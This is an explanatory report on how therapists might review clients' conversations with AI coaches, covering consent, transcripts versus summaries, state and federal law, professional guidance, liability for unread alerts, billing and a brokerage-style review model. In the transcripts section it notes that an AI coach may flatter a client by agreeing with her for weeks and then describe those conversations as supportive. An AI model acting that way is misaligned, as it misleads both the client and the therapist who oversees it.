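The response to an alert probably matters more than who reads it. Blanchard and Farber (2020), in *It is never okay to talk about suicide*, asked 66 therapy clients why they had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapists. Seventy percent cited practical consequences outside therapy, above all involuntary hospitalization. A notice that says only "we may contact emergency services" will frighten these clients. If its own records support it, the practice could explain that a reviewer normally phones first and that most calls end with a conversation and a plan.

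Review would achieve less if clients held back. In the earlier illustration, a practice handled 60 percent of concerning conversations in time. If one in five clients with something serious to say stopped telling the AI, the practice would handle only 48 percent of the original number in time. Those clients would also miss the AI's own crisis message. Reading conversations secretly to prevent this would breach the consent that makes the arrangement acceptable, and the first alert would reveal it.

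### Full transcripts, summaries or the client's choice

The strongest reason for giving the therapist full transcripts is that she can't see what a summary has left out. An AI that has been agreeing with the client for weeks may well describe the conversations as supportive. If the therapist has recommended the tool, she also needs a way to check what it has been telling her client.

Summaries take less time to read than full conversations and expose less of the client's life. A client who writes about her marriage and her sister's drinking may be glad to share what she wrote about the marriage with her therapist but want to keep the rest private. Her sister hasn't consented to any sharing. Full access also creates a problem for the therapist, because a lawyer can later ask why she didn't read something she had access to.

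Letting the client choose what to share protects her privacy best, and it may help her keep writing honestly. It works badly for problems she doesn't recognize, because she is unlikely to share a conversation in which the coach agreed that everything was her friend's fault. Someone who has decided to die may also share nothing.

Under the Utah guidance, monitoring may involve timely review of entire chat logs in medium- or higher-risk situations, while in low-risk ones the therapist may simply discuss the client's experience with the AI regularly. This is a sensible division, and a practice could apply it by giving therapists full transcripts for higher-risk clients and letting other clients mark conversations as private. The monitor would still read private conversations, and a serious alert would open the relevant passage to the reviewer on duty. Clients would have to know about that exception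 beforehand. They should also be able to see who has opened their conversations, which would discourage the therapist's colleagues from reading them out of curiosity.

Grow Therapy limits access to the treating provider and designated quality staff. That is reasonable for a large company, but in a practice with three therapists, the quality reviewer may be the client's neighbor. A practice that small would do better to exchange random audits with another practice, under a contract that protects the clients' records.

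### What the law requires

As of December 2026, the main state laws differ widely on whether an AI may talk with a therapist's clients. None of the laws below sets a deadline for a professional to read a conversation.

Reviewing conversations afterward does not make a supportive AI coach lawful under the Illinois act, which is the strictest on therapists. The act requires review only for AI-generated recommendations and treatment plans.

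The act also bars licensed professionals from letting AI "detect emotions or mental states". A monitor that checks for suicidal thoughts arguably does this, even if it scans only messages between clients and human staff, as Cerebral's did. AI may analyze anonymized data to track progress, subject to a professional's review, but an alert is useful only if it identifies the client. Regulators may read the ban more narrowly, but until they say so, a therapist in Illinois should get legal advice before turning on even a safety monitor. Each violation can cost up to $10,000.

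The Illinois act requires a client's consent when AI assists with a recorded or transcribed therapy session. The consent must be specific, written and revocable, and a client can't give it by accepting general terms of use. The act's definition of a licensed professional leaves out physicians, so its effect on psychiatrists is unclear.

The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025), in force since July 1, 2025, covers psychiatrists too. Providers may not use AI in connection with mental health care given directly to a patient. They may use it for administrative work, but must independently check the accuracy of its output for billing or session notes. The bill sets no time limit for the check. A provider who breaks these rules is guilty of unprofessional conduct and faces discipline by the licensing board. Companies face penalties of up to $15,000 per violation for offering an AI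 programmed to provide what would count as professional mental health care if a person provided it.

Utah allows mental health chatbots and regulates the companies that supply them. A supplier may not share a user's health information or messages with third parties, but it may give health information to a health care provider who requests it with the user's consent. Because this exception covers only health information, it's unclear whether consent would let the supplier release messages unrelated to health. A practice that wants full transcripts should settle this with the supplier and a lawyer first.

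The Utah act doesn't require anyone to read individual conversations either. It gives suppliers a defense against certain charges of unlawful or unprofessional conduct if they have filed a written policy with the state and were following it at the time. The policy must describe how licensed therapists take part in development and review, how the supplier responds in real time to acute risk of physical harm, and how it ensures regular, objective reviews of safety, accuracy and efficacy. A supplier could meet these requirements with a system like Grow Therapy's, but a weekly reading by a therapist would not meet the real-time requirement.

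New York has a law on AI companions but has not enacted a counterpart to the Illinois act. The New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) requires a companion to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and self-harm and for referring the user to crisis services. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) requires the companion to tell users they aren't communicating with a human, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours in a long one. Neither section requires professional review. An AI coach that remembers clients and asks about their feelings might count as a companion, so a New York practice should check the definition.

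The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S8484* (2025) would regulate AI in therapy much as Illinois does, but it was still in committee in March 2026. Practices with teenage clients have a nearer deadline of January 1, 2027, when a ban on a dozen "unsafe" companion features for users under 18 takes effect (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

Under federal rules, software that its maker intends to diagnose or treat a disorder is generally a medical device, while software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle generally isn't. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Mental Health* (2026), a guide for primary care providers, notes that AI tools built into clinical systems typically must comply with the federal health privacy law, HIPAA, and sometimes fall under Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulation. The FDA's category for computerized behavioral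 therapy covers prescription products that patients use alongside clinician-supervised treatment, but its description doesn't specify how often the clinician must read what the patient typed.

Federal law also exempts some software that advises professionals, if they can independently review the basis for its advice. A monitor that shows the client's words comes closer to meeting that condition than one that shows only a score, but the exemption has other conditions.

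| Law | AI conversations with therapy clients | What a professional must review | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois act | Banned if therapeutic, including emotional support | AI-generated recommendations and treatment plans | Before use, with no time limit |
| Nevada bill | Banned as part of direct care | AI-generated billing records and session notes | No time stated |
| Utah act | Allowed, with disclosure | No individual conversations, but suppliers who want the legal defense need regular safety reviews | "Regular" |
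| New York companion law | Allowed, with crisis referral and disclosure | Nothing | Not applicable |
| Federal device rules | Depend on the product's intended use | No individual conversations | Not applicable |

Other states have passed laws since, and lists of them vary. Ruder (2026), in *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*, counts Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont alongside Illinois and Nevada. Moen (2026), in *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*, lists six states with laws aimed at AI therapy, including Utah but not Colorado or Maine. The lists differ partly because Utah regulates chatbots without banning them and Moen includes only laws he could read in official texts.

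California's Senate Bill 903 would have required a licensed professional to validate AI-generated advice, according to So's *California pitches bill to block use of artificial intelligence chatbots* (2026). The governor vetoed the bill (The Professions Cloud, *California Vetoed Its AI Therapy Bill (SB 903)*, 2026).

A therapist who sees clients by video may have to follow several of these laws at once. Utah's act, for example, protects anyone who is in the state while using the chatbot, so it could apply to a client who is only visiting.

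### What psychologists' guidance adds

The American Psychological Association (APA) published ethical guidance on AI in professional practice in 2025. According to a summary on the company blog of Videra Health (2025), psychologists must tell patients when and how AI is involved in their care, and must remain the "conscious oversight" for anything it generates. *Ethical considerations in the use of generative artificial intelligence in psychological practice*, from the American Board of Professional Psychology (ABPP), uses the same phrase to mean controlling and adjusting the output so that it does no harm.

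That is easy to apply to a draft note, which the psychologist can correct before anyone relies on it, but much harder to apply to a midnight chat, because the client reads the output before the psychologist can review it. Scult and colleagues cite the guidance in support of "substantive clinician oversight" and conclude that selective review can provide it. A therapist could cite the same guidance equally well to support reading every conversation.

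The APA's November 2025 health advisory deals more directly with clients who use chatbots between sessions. It describes such tools as a possible supplement to therapy but not a substitute. It recommends that clinicians ask patients about their use, make sure patients understand the main parts of their treatment plan, and check in regularly to review any guidance from an AI. The recommendation doesn't define "regularly", and a therapist could follow it by asking questions in session, without opening a transcript.

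### Alerts that nobody read

An unread alert can put a therapist in a worse legal position than no alert. Negligence cases often depend on what a professional knew or should have known. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist's duty to protect a potential victim arises when she determines, or by professional standards should have determined, that her patient is a serious danger to someone. If a client reveals a plan to hurt his brother only to an AI that his therapist can't see, it is hard to argue that she should have known, but much easier if the system sent her the message and recorded that she never opened it.

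Even a careful therapist can produce such a record. At two alerts a week, she receives about 104 a year. If she opens 95 percent of them on time, she misses about five, and two or three of those will be correct. Most of the misses will cause no harm, but all of them stay in the log.

The same problem arises with mandated reporting, the duty to tell the authorities about matters such as child abuse. The Utah guidance applies this duty to conversations between a client and an AI to the extent that the therapist monitors them. A therapist who reads every transcript therefore takes on more reporting duties than one who asks about the AI once a month, which, taken alone, gives therapists a reason to monitor less.

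Not reviewing conversations also carries legal risk. A court can examine a therapist's decision to recommend an AI to a client with a history of suicide attempts without arranging any monitoring. The client's lawyer could cite Utah's advice on reading entire logs in higher-risk cases as evidence of what a careful therapist does. Illinois makes licensed professionals fully responsible for all interactions and outputs of the AI they are permitted to use, whether or not they have read them. The Australian Psychological Society also holds psychologists responsible for any outputs their technology generates.

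It is unclear how courts will weigh these risks. In the meantime, a practice shouldn't switch on a type of alert until it has someone to answer it, and should switch the alert off if that person leaves. It also shouldn't promise clients more review than it does. A client who is told "your therapist reviews your conversations" may rely on a reading that never happens. Describing the review as a weekly digest and a random sample gives the client and the court a fairer standard. Escalation to a second person helps most, because an alert that is passed on after 30 minutes is much less likely to go unread.

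### Paying for review time

Medicare, the US public insurance program for older and disabled people, pays clinicians to remotely review data from certain digital mental health treatments. Billing code G0553, introduced in 2025, covers the first 20 minutes a clinician spends each month managing a patient's use of the treatment, including reviewing what the patient entered. The clinician must also have at least one live exchange with the patient or a caregiver that month. The product needs FDA clearance or a similar authorization, so an ordinary AI coach doesn't qualify. When an FDA advisory committee discussed generative AI for mental health in November 2025, the agency had not yet authorized any generative AI product for that use.

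Even if a coach did qualify, payment by the minute would be a poor fit for efficient review. Reading all of a client's conversations, at three a week, takes about 81 minutes a month, well over the 20-minute minimum. Reading her weekly digest and opening three links takes about nine minutes a month, so a therapist who reviews this way would also have to spend 11 minutes on the phone with the client to reach the minimum. In 2026 Medicare added codes for shorter periods of remote monitoring, but those start at ten minutes, so nine would still be too few.

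These codes also don't pay for the work that makes review safe, such as waiting through a quiet night for alerts or reading 300 random conversations to find out what the monitor misses. The practice or the vendor has to fund this work another way, such as through a subscription fee. A monthly payment per client that depended on meeting response times would suit the work better, although it would give practices an incentive to close alerts quickly.

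### What brokerage firms do

US brokerage firms have reviewed their employees' letters and emails to clients for decades, under rules that don't require them to read everything. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees these firms, sets the requirements in Rule 3110. Under the version in force in 2025, a firm must have written procedures for reviewing correspondence, suited to its size, business and customers. The review must identify certain subjects, including customer complaints, instructions, and anything involving customers' money or securities. The firm decides how much of the remaining correspondence to read according to risk.

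A firm that doesn't review all correspondence before it goes out has to train its staff in its correspondence procedures, document the training, and check that staff follow the procedures. It must record who did each review, the date, what they read, and what the firm did about any significant problem. Simply opening a message doesn't count as reviewing it. A supervisor may delegate the reading but remains responsible for it. FINRA reminded firms in 2024 that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology.

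A psychologists' association could borrow much of this. It could list the subjects that a professional must always see, such as statements about suicide, advice about a particular drug, and complaints about the AI. For everything else, each practice would write down how it selects conversations and why, and keep the same kind of record as a brokerage firm. If a conversation went unread, the record would show a court that the practice had reasonably decided not to select it. The record would also show which alerts someone had opened and ignored.

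Parts of FINRA's rule transfer poorly to therapy. A firm can often repay a customer who lost money through bad advice, so finding the letter that gave the advice a month later still helps him. A therapy practice has to respond to a risk of suicide within minutes, and no sampling plan can ensure that. The rule also assumes that a supervisor checks someone else's letters. A therapist who works alone would be checking her own tool, so she would need a colleague to look at her records once or twice a year.

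The brokerage model's weakest part is that it sets no minimum amount to read, so a practice could document a policy of reading almost nothing and follow it. A professional body could require review of a random sample of unflagged conversations, pooled across small practices, and ask vendors to publish the results. In return, it could press legislators to give therapists a defense like Utah's, which now protects only suppliers. A therapist who had filed her review plan and could show that she followed it would then have less reason to avoid reading conversations.
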